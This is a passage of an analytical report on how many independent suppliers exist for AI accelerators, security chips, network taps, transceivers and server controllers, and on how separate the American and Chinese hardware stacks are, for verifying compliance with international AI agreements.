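Commercial pressure does not always lead companies to add suppliers where they would most help verification. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. So they had more reason to look for extra packaging and memory than for another foundry. That may be changing, because TechInsights reports a shortage of leading-edge foundry capacity in 2026.

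### TSMC outside Taiwan

TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but that plant does not add a new supplier. A second site helps against a dishonest employee in one factory, or a government with power over only one of the locations. It helps much less against a compromise of TSMC's central systems, because the company can send the same customer data and production instructions to both sites.

If a chip made in Arizona is packaged in Taiwan, a saboteur at the packaging plant can still reach it. Packaging it in the United States would prevent this, and SemiMedia reports that TSMC plans to expand there.

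### Custom chips and other packagers

Accelerators from cloud companies add designs but usually no factories. If a new cloud company's chip took 10% of the market and the four existing designers' shares shrank in proportion, the effective number of designers would rise from 2.2 to 2.6. If Broadcom did the physical design, as it does for Google, the effective number of physical designers would rise only to 2.4. The effective number of foundries would remain 1 if TSMC made the chip.

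Packaging could become more diverse without a new foundry. TrendForce compares CoWoS with Intel's EMIB, which connects neighbouring chips through small pieces of silicon set into the substrate. If Intel packaged a processor made by TSMC, it would be a separate source of packaging, which would help guard against implants added at that stage but not against those already in the processor.

Some apparent choices don't add a new chip design or a new factory. Dell and Supermicro both sell servers with the same Nvidia accelerators. TSMC's planned increase in 3-nanometre production, to 165,000 wafers a month according to Zeng, will make chips easier to obtain but won't make their sources more independent.

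| Change | New accelerator design? | New chip factory? | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing accelerator made by Samsung, Intel or Rapidus | No, though the layout changes | Yes, with a new owner | Chip logic, EUV machines |
| Existing accelerator made by TSMC in Arizona | No | Yes, with the same owner | Chip logic, TSMC's process and systems |
| New cloud company's chip made by TSMC | Yes | No | Foundry, and perhaps the physical designer |
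| Intel packaging for a TSMC chip | No | No, only a new packaging plant | Chip logic, foundry |
| Nvidia chip in another company's server | No | No | The whole accelerator |

More factories would also complicate verification. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking AI chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Each additional foundry is another possible source of undeclared chips for inspectors to watch. A second and third foundry might be worth the extra monitoring, but a dozen could make the chips much harder to count.

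The best combination in principle would have three production chains. One would use TSMC for the processor and packaging, with SK hynix memory. Another would use Samsung for the processor, packaging and memory. The third would use Intel for the processor and packaging, with Micron memory, provided Micron did not buy its base dies from TSMC. If each chain also had a different accelerator designer, a single corrupt designer, foundry, packager or memory maker could compromise only one chain. But all three chains would still need ASML's machines, and their designers would probably use many of the same design tools.

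## How many independent sources of security chips and monitoring equipment are there?

Security chips and monitoring devices are much simpler than AI accelerators, so more companies can make them. Outside China, a buyer can choose among at least four makers of secure elements and at least five makers of network taps. But many brands buy the same chip or software from one supplier, so there are fewer independent sources than brands. Since 2017, researchers have twice found a serious flaw in code that one German chip maker had supplied to many other companies.

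### Who makes the security chips

Secure elements protect the keys in bank cards, passports and login tokens, and trusted platform modules (TPMs) do a similar job in computers. The main makers of secure elements outside China include Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Samsung. Some TPMs are separate chips (discrete TPMs), and others are part of the computer's main processor.

*Lessons learned from blackbox analyses of software and hardware cryptographic implementations* (Švenda, 2025) describes tests of more than 80 versions of TPM firmware from six vendors. Only three of them, Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton, make discrete TPMs, which are chips separate from the main processor. A TPM inside an Intel or AMD processor is a poor check on that processor, since one backdoor could compromise both. A verifier that wants a root of trust outside the main processor therefore has about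 three suppliers to choose from.

Reliable market shares for either kind of chip are hard to find, and the best evidence is indirect. A flaw found in 2017 affected only chips with Infineon's code. Švenda reports that it affected 25–30% of the world's TPMs, so Infineon must have made at least that share of them.

### ROCA: one library in a billion chips

Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered that flaw and named it ROCA. The flaw was in Infineon's library for generating keys for RSA, a common method of encrypting and signing data. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and the method is safe only if nobody can work out those primes. The library should have picked them at random, but it picked them from a much smaller set with a recognisable pattern. According to Švenda, finding the primes behind a typical 2,048-bit key would take about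 140 processor-years if Infineon's library had generated it, compared with more than six quadrillion for a properly random key.

The library was in one to two billion chips. Austria, Estonia, Slovakia and Spain had issued national identity cards that contained it. SiliconANGLE's *Serious encryption flaw in Infineon chips exposes billions of devices to attack* (2017) lists Fujitsu, Google, HP, Lenovo and Microsoft among the brands with affected products. A buyer who chose one HP laptop and one Lenovo laptop for diversity could have got the same flaw in both. Deral Heiland of the security company Rapid7 told SiliconANGLE that the industry had no effective way to track which products contained the library.

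A flaw like this would be especially damaging to attestation, because the verifier needs each chip's public key to check its signatures, and an attacker could work out the private key from the public key alone. The attacker could then forge the chip's statements without physical access to the chip.

The discovery also gave buyers a way to look for shared code. The researchers had collected more than 60 million keys from 22 software libraries and 16 smart cards, and found that each way of choosing primes leaves slight statistical traces that often reveal which library made a key. A verifier could use the same method to check whether two brands of security chip contain the same key-generation code, even if the makers refuse to say. Matching traces would be strong evidence of a common origin, but different traces would prove much less, because two chips can generate keys differently and still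 share the code that signs with them.

### EUCLEAK: fourteen years and about 80 certificates

In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab found a second flaw in Infineon's library, in the code for ECDSA, another common signature method. The time the chip took for one calculation depended on a secret value. An attacker with suitable equipment next to the chip could detect the timing differences in its electromagnetic emissions and eventually recover the signing key. The flaw, which NinjaLab called EUCLEAK, affected every existing version of Infineon's TPMs, as well as YubiKey 5 login tokens with firmware older than version 5.7.

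The flaw persisted through at least one change of chip generation. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) lists 18 Infineon security chips certified from 2009 onwards, in four families with manufacturing processes from 90 to 28 nanometres. Roche found the leak in the old chip inside the YubiKey and in two newer product lines, so buying an older and a newer model from the same maker would not have avoided it.

Certification did not catch the flaw either. Governments and companies rely on Common Criteria, an international scheme in which specialist laboratories evaluate security products. NinjaLab counts about 80 evaluations at the scheme's highest level that missed the flaw over 14 years. If each had had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the probability of all 80 missing it would have been 0.95^80, or about 1.7%. So either each evaluation had very little chance of finding the flaw, or the evaluators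 tended to miss it for the same reasons.

Švenda suggests some reasons. Laboratories have only a few weeks for each product, and they want to keep the chip maker as a customer. Chip makers keep most details secret, so outside researchers have to work without the design. Changing a certified product also requires an expensive new certification, which discourages improvements. A verifier should therefore not treat many certificates for one library as a substitute for a second library.

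Exposure to EUCLEAK depended on the code and only indirectly on the chip, so products with the same Infineon chip could differ in whether they were vulnerable. Yubico replaced Infineon's library with its own in firmware version 5.7, and the token maker Feitian runs its own library on the Infineon chips in its current products. As far as NinjaLab knows, neither library has the flaw.

The attack requires physical access, which makes it unlikely for most owners of a login token. Under an AI agreement, though, the verifier's security chips would sit in the prover's data centre for years. The verifier would have to rely on sealed enclosures and cameras to stop anyone from getting close enough to measure them.

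Repairs can take a long time to reach the end of a supply chain. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security recertified three versions of Infineon's TPMs with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. The office left manufacturers that use certified parts to tell their own customers about updates. A verifier that buys a finished network tap may be several companies away from the maker of the tap's security chip, so it would need a contract that obliges each of those companies to pass on warnings.

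In 2021 NinjaLab reported a flaw in the signature code of an older family of NXP chips, which Google used in its Titan login tokens. NXP and Infineon had separate libraries with different flaws, but a skilled laboratory could have extracted keys from both companies' chips.

### One open design or several secret ones?

Švenda's group tested more than 25 hardware wallets, which store the keys to cryptocurrency, and found almost nothing wrong with their cryptography. He partly credits good open-source code, which wallet makers can copy and repair together. Makers of smart cards and TPMs keep their code secret, so they learn little from each other's mistakes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because wallets also perform fewer functions and give outsiders less to test.

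Two projects are developing open designs for roots of trust. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started, is a block of circuitry that designers can build into a larger chip such as a processor or an accelerator. OpenTitan, which began at Google, is a design for a complete security chip. Anyone can inspect either design, but any mistake in a design carries over to every product that uses it.

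Caliptra and OpenTitan have both moved from design into products. In June 2026, the Taiwanese company Aspeed (2026) presented a full line of products with second-generation Caliptra. Aspeed is the largest maker of the chips that manage servers, so its use of Caliptra could spread the design widely. Google began producing OpenTitan chips with Nuvoton in 2025.

If Nvidia, Google and AMD all put Caliptra in their accelerators, three of the four big designers outside China would have the same root of trust. Those three sold 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's figures for the third quarter of 2025. The effective number of accelerator designers would be about 1.2 for flaws in Caliptra, compared with 2.2 for flaws in the rest of the chip.

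Whether that is a good trade depends on how many devices an attacker must defeat. Suppose that a secret design has a 10% chance of containing a serious undiscovered flaw and that an open design, with more reviewers, has a 2% chance. If flaws in different designs are independent, a verifier that uses two security chips faces these risks:

| Pair of chips | Both are flawed | At least one is flawed |
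|---|---|---|
| Two secret designs | 1% | 19% |
| Two copies of one open design | 2% | 2% |
| One open and one secret design | 0.2% | 12% |
| Two different open designs | 0.04% | 4% |

The middle column applies when a statement is valid only with both chips' signatures, because a forger then needs both keys. In that case, two secret designs are safer than two copies of the open one, even though each secret design is five times as likely to be flawed. The right-hand column applies when each chip guards something the prover wants to keep secret. One flawed chip is then enough to cause a leak, so copies of the best available design are safest.

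With these numbers, two different open designs do best against forgery and nearly as well as possible against leaks. Caliptra and OpenTitan would be an imperfect pair, because Google helped start both projects and Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits. Since both designs are open, though, a verifier can read them and list exactly which circuits they share. With secret designs, it would have to trust the makers or look for signs of shared circuits from the outside.

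Publishing a design doesn't show that a finished chip matches it. A foundry can still add an implant, and each manufacturer's layout may leak secrets in its own way.

### Network taps and the chips inside them

Monitoring equipment has a similar pattern of many brands and few suppliers of the most important parts:

| Equipment or part | Main makers | Effective number of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Arista, LDA, Napatech, Neox, Infodas | At most 5 among these makers |
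| Large FPGAs | AMD, Altera | At most 2 |
| Optical transceivers | Innolight, Coherent, Eoptolink, Lumentum and others | 5–9 |
| Signal processors for transceivers | Broadcom, Marvell | At most 2 |
| Server controllers | Aspeed, Nuvoton | 1.7–2.0 |

Nobody yet sells a tap designed for AI agreements, but stock exchanges and governments use similar devices. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) names products from the five makers in the table. Germany's main stock exchange, for example, has installed dozens of Arista's devices to record traders' messages with precise timestamps.

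All five products use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. FPGAs suit a tap because they can read and hash traffic at full speed without running ordinary software. AMD and Altera make most of the large, fast ones. If all five tap makers needed a large, fast FPGA and each bought from only one of these two companies, at least three would share a supplier.

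FPGAs offer some protection against a corrupt foundry. When the foundry makes the chip, it doesn't know which part will later compute a hash or hold a key, so it is hard to put an implant in the right place. For this reason, Infodas loads the circuits into its network card in a secure facility. The card is approved for German, EU and NATO information up to SECRET. The protection is weaker if the saboteur can guess the layout or attack the part of the chip that loads the circuits. FPGA makers also supply the software that turns a circuit description into settings for their chips, so two tap brands with AMD FPGAs would probably depend on the same AMD software too.

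AMD and Altera use different foundries for some of their large chips. TSMC makes AMD's Kintex UltraScale+ family, which Cankaya uses as an example, and Intel makes Altera's Agilex 7 chips. Two taps, one built around each, would have separate designers, tools and foundries. A buyer can't get that much separation from the four big brands of accelerator.

Slower taps would widen the choice of suppliers further. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 accelerators serving a chatbot sends less than one gigabit of data a second to the outside world. Lattice and Microchip, which specialise in smaller FPGAs, make chips that should handle that speed. If the verifier put a slow tap on each group instead of fast taps at the edge of the building, it could choose among four FPGA makers instead of two. But a data centre with 200,000 accelerators has nearly 800 such groups, and the verifier would have to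 guard a tap at each. The estimate also covers only text. Cankaya's cost calculations allow for a hundred times as much traffic, which would probably be too much for the smaller chips.

### Chinese transceivers in American data centres

An optical transceiver is a module at the end of a fibre that converts electrical signals to light and back. Data centres use large numbers of them. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) estimates that more than 42 million high-speed modules shipped in 2025.

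The Chinese company Innolight had about 27% of transceiver revenue in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). The American company Coherent had about 17%, followed by China's Eoptolink, and Lumentum of the United States had about 6%. Cignal AI ranks Eoptolink ahead of Coherent. Counterpoint Research's figures imply an effective number of suppliers between 5 and 9, depending on how the remaining revenue is split among the other companies. By this measure, transceiver supply is more diverse than any stage of accelerator production.

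The number of independent sources is much lower if the threat is a government that can give orders to all its companies. Chinese makers together have about 60% of revenue and two-thirds of units. Counting China as one source and all other countries as another gives an effective number of 1.9 sources.

Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 90% of leading Chinese makers' revenue from the fastest modules comes from abroad, mostly from American cloud companies. It expects that Western suppliers would need more than one or two years to replace these makers. Innolight and Eoptolink also have factories in Thailand, so buyers can't tell from the country of assembly on a label who owns the supplier.

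In August 2026, Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to bar imports of new models of Chinese data center devices because it feared data theft, malware and disruption. In September, the commission's final rules on equipment approval left Chinese transceivers out of the restrictions, according to *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026). However, the rules do restrict parts from companies on a security list, and BTW Media notes that these parts could include transceivers.

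A later ban on transceivers might do little for diversity. The FCC has based its recent bans on where a product is made. Arnold & Porter's *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) predicts that a transceiver ban on the same basis would also cover modules that American companies design but assemble abroad. The ban could therefore remove some non-Chinese choices along with the Chinese ones.

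Chinese and American modules also share parts. Innolight and Eoptolink buy their signal processors, the chips that clean up the fast electrical signals, from Broadcom and Marvell. They buy lasers and other optical chips from Japan's Mitsubishi Electric and from Lumentum and Coherent, which are also their rivals. A flaw in a Broadcom signal processor would affect both an Innolight module and an American module that use it, so the two count as one source for that flaw.

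The newest signal processors also need advanced factories. *Broadcom's DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell* (Burke, 2026) describes a Broadcom model for next-generation modules that uses a 3-nanometre process. TSMC is the most likely manufacturer because it dominates production at that level.

How much a corrupt transceiver could do depends on its position. If a module in the prover's network changed the data, the tap would record a hash that didn't match the prover's own copy, and the change would look like a violation. A subtler module could hide a message in slight variations in its light that the tap ignores. Cankaya proposes an active tap for the links that leave the building. It receives the signal, delays it and sends out a fresh copy, which should remove such messages. But this tap has its own transceivers, and if they came from the same corrupt supplier, they might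 pass the message on.

The verifier can avoid that supplier fairly cheaply. Cankaya estimates that 300 transceivers and 150 FPGAs, costing about $885,000, would be enough for all the traffic leaving a very large data centre. Those transceivers amount to less than one in 100,000 of the high-speed modules the industry shipped in 2025, so a shortage that would delay an entire American data centre would hardly affect an order of that size.

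### The controllers that report power and temperature

Nearly every server contains a baseboard management controller, a small computer that keeps running when the main processor is off. It reports temperature and power draw, and lets an operator restart the server or update its software remotely. A verifier could use its readings to estimate the load on the accelerators.

Aspeed had 70% of the world market for server-management controllers in late 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024), and DIGITIMES still described it as dominant in March 2026. Nuvoton is the other main supplier. The effective number of suppliers would be 1.7 if Nuvoton had the rest of the market, and would approach 2.0 if many small companies shared it. Aspeed had more competition before 2016, when it bought Broadcom's server-management business, which made a rival line of controllers.

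Choosing different server brands helps only a little. If two brands pick their controllers independently and in line with market shares, both will have Aspeed chips 49% of the time. Servers also contain more controllers than they used to. Liu's *Nuvoton BMC demand grows as per-rack chip count rises to 120* reports up to 120 in one rack. A flaw in one supplier's product could therefore affect many readings at once.

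Power is easier to measure independently than network traffic, because the verifier can put its own meter on the cable that feeds a rack. A simple meter doesn't need an Aspeed chip. The power readings from the servers' controllers should roughly add up to the meter's reading, so a cheater would have to falsify both to hide extra work. The meter can check only the total, so the verifier still needs the controllers to show how the power was divided among the servers.

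### When the watcher and the watched have the same maker

Monitoring equipment adds most when its makers had no part in producing the accelerators. That is harder to arrange than it sounds, because several companies supply both:

| Company | Role in accelerators | Role in security or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Makes the processors of the four big designers | Makes AMD's FPGAs and Aspeed's newest controllers |
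| Broadcom | Does the physical design of Google's TPUs | Supplies signal processors for transceivers |
| Marvell | Works on chips for Amazon and Microsoft | Supplies signal processors for transceivers |
| AMD | Designs accelerators | Designs FPGAs for taps |
| Nvidia | Designs accelerators | Supplies transceivers |
| Samsung | Makes memory and some processors | Makes secure elements |

An FPGA and an accelerator from AMD contain mostly different circuits, so an ordinary design error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Sharing a supplier matters more for deliberate sabotage. A government that could coerce AMD might arrange for an accelerator to do undeclared work and for the FPGA-based tap beside it to ignore the resulting traffic.

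A verifier can avoid some overlaps by choosing monitoring equipment from suppliers that didn't work on the data centre's chips. For a building full of Google's TPUs, it could choose taps with Intel-made FPGAs from Altera and avoid transceivers with Broadcom's signal processors. Marvell would then be the obvious source of signal processors for the fastest links. In an Amazon data centre, the verifier might choose Broadcom instead, because Marvell works on Amazon's chips. But if TSMC made both companies' signal processors, the verifier would still rely on the foundry that made the accelerators. It would need slower modules with chips from another foundry, or a direct way to check what the tap had recorded.

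## How separate are the American and Chinese hardware stacks?

Chinese companies now design most of the AI accelerators sold in China, and SMIC, the country's leading foundry, makes the newest Huawei models. But Chinese factories still install more foreign machines than Chinese ones, many older Huawei accelerators contain parts from Taiwan and South Korea, and several Chinese processors derive from foreign designs.

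A hardware stack is everything that goes into making and running a kind of computer, from factory tools to system software. Each layer of China's stack may be domestic, dependent on foreign supply, or derived from foreign work. A foreign supplier could tamper with its deliveries to China, or a foreign government could stop them. If a Chinese company licensed a design years ago and now develops it alone, those risks are gone, but the design may still contain mistakes from the original. A verifier that wants chips with different flaws therefore has to check where each design came from as well as who supplies it now.

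### Many designers, one foundry

TrendForce forecasts that Chinese chip companies, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take 56% of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 46% a year earlier. It expects chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to take another 23%, leaving 21% for foreign suppliers (Deng, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, 2026).

Nvidia once had about 95% of the Chinese market, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The research firm Bernstein put its share at about 40% in 2025 and predicted that in 2026 Nvidia would have 8% and Huawei about 50% (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). Under that prediction, the effective number of accelerator suppliers in China is between 2.3 and 3.9, depending on how other companies divide the remaining 42%. Even the low end of that range is at least as high as the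 2.2 outside China, although the two figures may be based on different units.

There are far fewer foundries than chip designers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes 15 companies competing for the same production lines. The effective number of foundries for advanced Chinese accelerators is therefore close to 1, as it is for the four big designers outside China.

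More chip designs are coming. Epoch AI names Biren, Baidu and Alibaba among the companies increasing production, and Li (2026) reports in *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips* that AI model developers are also starting to design chips. A Baidu chip in a Baidu data centre would raise the same doubt as a TPU in a Google data centre, because the operator would have designed the chip used to verify its compliance.

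Huawei has announced accelerators up to 2030. It is selling the Ascend 950 now, and its next chip will arrive nine months early, according to *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026). *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026) gives the new dates. The Ascend 960DT, which is meant for training and for generating output, is due in the first quarter of 2027, and a second version that processes users' prompts is due in the third. The 970 should follow in 2028, the 980 in 2029 and the 990 in 2030.

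Huawei's successive Ascend chips probably share much of their circuitry, so a 950 and a 960 would make a poor pair for a verifier that wants independent designs. A Huawei chip and a Cambricon chip would be a better pair, although Huawei licensed an AI circuit from Cambricon for its 2017 phone processor, the Kirin 970. Huawei later developed its own architecture, Da Vinci, for the Ascend line.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million accelerators from Nvidia, and that the Ascend chips will have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. This is a serious handicap for Chinese AI companies but a minor one for a verifier, because an order of 1,000 chips for re-running declared work would take less than 0.1% of Huawei's output for the year.

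DeepSeek and other leading Chinese AI developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic hardware to run them, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train one model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run. If an agreement limited training today, inspectors in China would find many of the same accelerators as inspectors in the United States.

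### Software above the chip

Huawei's system software for Ascend, CANN, is the counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Both translate an AI developer's program into instructions for the accelerator, but they are separate products.

The American and Chinese hardware stacks are becoming less separate for programmers. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's earlier Ascend chips were incompatible with programs written for Nvidia's, but the Ascend 950 has extra circuits for the style of parallel execution that CUDA depends on. Huawei is also connecting Ascend to PyTorch, Triton and vLLM, open-source programs from the United States that many developers use with Nvidia chips. These changes make it easier for a verifier to run one program on both makes of accelerator. But a bug in PyTorch could then produce the same wrong result on Ascend and Nvidia chips, even if they have no circuits in common.

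### Taiwanese and Korean parts in the Ascend 910C

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator in 2025, had a Chinese design and foreign parts. TechInsights took apart several samples and found that TSMC had made their processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The memory was an older type from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

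Huawei got around American export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, cited sources who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies used in Huawei's 910C accelerator. TrendForce notes that each 910C has two dies, so that would be enough for a million accelerators.

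Judging the independence of these chips by nationality could be misleading. A verifier might re-run a computation on an Nvidia H100 and an Ascend 910C. The designs come from rival countries, but TSMC may have made both processors, and SK hynix may have supplied memory for both. The pair would protect well against a mistake in Nvidia's logic but poorly against a problem at TSMC.

However, if TSMC believed it was making the dies for Sophgo, a saboteur there would have had trouble targeting Huawei with an implant. An ordinary manufacturing defect could still have affected both customers' dies.

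The Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC than the 910C does. The change of foundry also led to a new layout, with two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each instead of two of about 665. According to Epoch AI, this is probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, which matters more on SMIC's less mature process. Because the layout is new, layout errors in the 910C probably did not carry over unchanged, but errors in the underlying logic may have.

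### The machines inside SMIC

SMIC makes advanced chips without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, because the United States and its allies do not let China buy EUV machines. It uses an older method, immersion lithography, which shines light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a thin layer of purified water to focus it more sharply (Lee 2026, *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print finer patterns in fewer steps. To get similar detail from an immersion machine, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times, and each exposure can introduce a misalignment or a defect.

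SMIC's chips are still well behind TSMC's. Epoch AI puts the transistor density of SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. It expects the twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

SMIC's immersion lithography machines have come mainly from ASML, which also supplies TSMC. China accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has begun making Chinese replacements, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. These machines still need testing and do not match ASML's. China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it was years from production when Reuters reported on it in December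 2025.

Even a Chinese machine may have foreign parts. SMIC and Huawei are testing the first advanced Chinese immersion machine, which the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng helped to develop. Its projection lenses come from Germany's Zeiss, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026), although Zeiss says that it sells such lenses only to ASML. Another Chinese maker, SMEE, appears to have gone further towards domestic supply. It told visitors to a recent product display that more than 90% of the key components in its lithography machines for chip factories come from China, according to *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

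Materials are another dependency. To print a pattern, a factory coats the wafer with resist, a chemical that reacts to light. James (2026) reports in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the kind of resist that immersion machines need.

Chinese tools made up about 35% of the equipment of all types installed at chip factories in China in 2025, up from 25% in 2024 (Wang, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, 2026). If that share keeps rising by ten percentage points a year, Chinese tools would become the majority in 2027. Growth may slow before then, because lithography is one of the hardest kinds of equipment to replace.

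These dependencies are less worrying for verification than they look. A fault in one of ASML's models might spoil wafers at both SMIC and TSMC, but spoiled wafers usually fail the factory's tests, and planting a backdoor through a lithography machine would be equally hard at both. SMIC and TSMC have different owners, staff and production processes, so they count as two sources when the concern is a dishonest foundry, even though both use ASML's machines.

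### Memory from several places at once

Huawei designs the memory for its Ascend 950 chips but needs other companies to make it. The main Chinese manufacturer is CXMT, which developed its early products partly from the technology of Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT has only recently begun to make HBM in quantity.

Until now Huawei has relied heavily on foreign HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and smugglers have brought in more since. Epoch AI estimates the sources for 2026 as follows, with the warning that its figures for smuggling are highly speculative:

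| Accelerator | Number made in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

On these figures, 34% of this year's Ascend chips have foreign memory, as do 68% of those with HBM. All Ascend 950DTs have the same product name, but one in four would have foreign memory, so a verifier would have to check individual chips.

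Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year, after which the foreign share will depend mainly on smuggling. CXMT should go from starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028.

### Packaging is a Chinese strength

Foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to China for decades, and JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have become large and experienced packagers. Huawei's plans depend on them. Each of its next two generations of accelerators is supposed to double computing power, but the manufacturing process will barely improve, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package.

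Huawei also wants to stack processor dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and expects to reach the Ascend line in 2030. Stacking requires hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads on two pieces of silicon directly, without solder. The leading hybrid bonding machines come from EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands, and export controls do not cover them. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's revenue in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Naura, a Chinese company, introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

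The American stack also relies on the Chinese one for packaging. Tongfu bought a majority stake in AMD's packaging plants in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, in 2016, and still packages chips for AMD. The same company may therefore have packaged both an AMD processor and a Chinese one. Chinese optical transceivers in American data centres also link the two stacks.

### Five weeks without American design tools

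Chinese chip designers, like those elsewhere, rely mainly on design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the three companies they needed licences to supply it to China. The department withdrew the requirement in early July, after a trade deal in which China agreed to ease its controls on rare earths. The restriction gave Chinese designers a strong reason to look for alternatives, though they could hardly have changed tools in those five weeks.

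The reversal did not help Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. American companies need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on this list. Huawei announced in 2023 that it had worked with Chinese companies to develop tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above. The Ascend 950 needs a finer process, and it is unclear which tools Huawei used for it, possibly newer Chinese tools or older copies of American ones. If Huawei used old copies, the chip could share a layout fault with American chips from the same period, and Huawei would not have received later corrections.

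Design tools are among the few foreign dependencies that both come from a shared supplier and offer a practical way to alter a circuit. A government that corrupted one widely used tool could, in principle, affect chips from both countries, but it would have to avoid detection by designers who compare the finished layout with the original logic.

### Processors with foreign ancestors

Every AI server also needs ordinary processors, which load programs and pass data to the accelerators. A verifier might use the same kinds of processor in its own monitoring equipment. China has at least six families, with very different degrees of foreign ancestry:

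| Family | Instruction set | Origin of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Hygon | x86 | Licensed from AMD's first Zen generation |
| Zhaoxin | x86 | Descended from processors of Taiwan's VIA |
| Kunpeng | Arm | Huawei's own cores under an Arm licence |
| Phytium | Arm | Its own cores under an Arm licence |
| Loongson | LoongArch, earlier MIPS | Its own cores, first built for an American instruction set |
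| XuanTie | RISC-V | Alibaba's own cores for an open instruction set |

Among Chinese processors, Hygon's are the most closely related to an American design. In 2016 AMD agreed to license its Zen design to joint ventures with a Chinese partner, and the first Hygon processors were nearly identical to AMD's server chips of the time. After the United States put Hygon on the Entity List in 2019, AMD stopped passing on new technology, and Hygon has developed the design by itself since then. Mistakes AMD made before the split could still be in both companies' products, but a later mistake by either company would probably be in only one. A drawback of the separation is that each company now has to find and fix the old mistakes on its own.

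Zhaoxin has a similar history. VIA and the Shanghai city government founded it in 2013, and its early processors came from work by Centaur, a VIA subsidiary in Texas. Zhaoxin has since redesigned its cores, so its newer products should share fewer flaws with the originals.

Kunpeng and Phytium processors are more independent than their Arm licences suggest. Arm sells two main kinds of licence. One provides a finished processor core, including any flaws in it. The other lets a company design its own core for Arm's instruction set, as Huawei did for the Kunpeng 920. Two processors designed this way understand the same commands but need not share any circuits. Their designers still work from the same specification, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did when they made overlapping mistakes.

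Loongson began with MIPS, an American instruction set, and introduced its own, LoongArch, in 2021. Critics noted that much of MIPS remained in it. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, designs the XuanTie processors. They use RISC-V, an instruction set that began at the University of California, Berkeley, and that anyone may use without a licence. Alibaba has published the designs of several XuanTie cores, so a foreign verifier can inspect them for copied circuitry, which it cannot do with Hygon's.

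Some Chinese graphics processors contain foreign-designed circuits too. Innosilicon built its Fantasy series around graphics designs from Imagination Technologies, a British company that licenses related designs to chip makers in other countries. Hygon's AI accelerators use software compatible with AMD's. A Chinese name on a graphics chip or accelerator is therefore weak evidence that its circuits were designed in China.

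### Chinese cryptography, partly on American foundations

China has its own standard algorithms for signatures (SM2), hashing (SM3) and encryption (SM4). Their closest counterparts in American products are ECDSA, SHA-256 and AES. China has published the algorithms and international standards include them, so an American verifier can check an SM2 signature with software it wrote itself.

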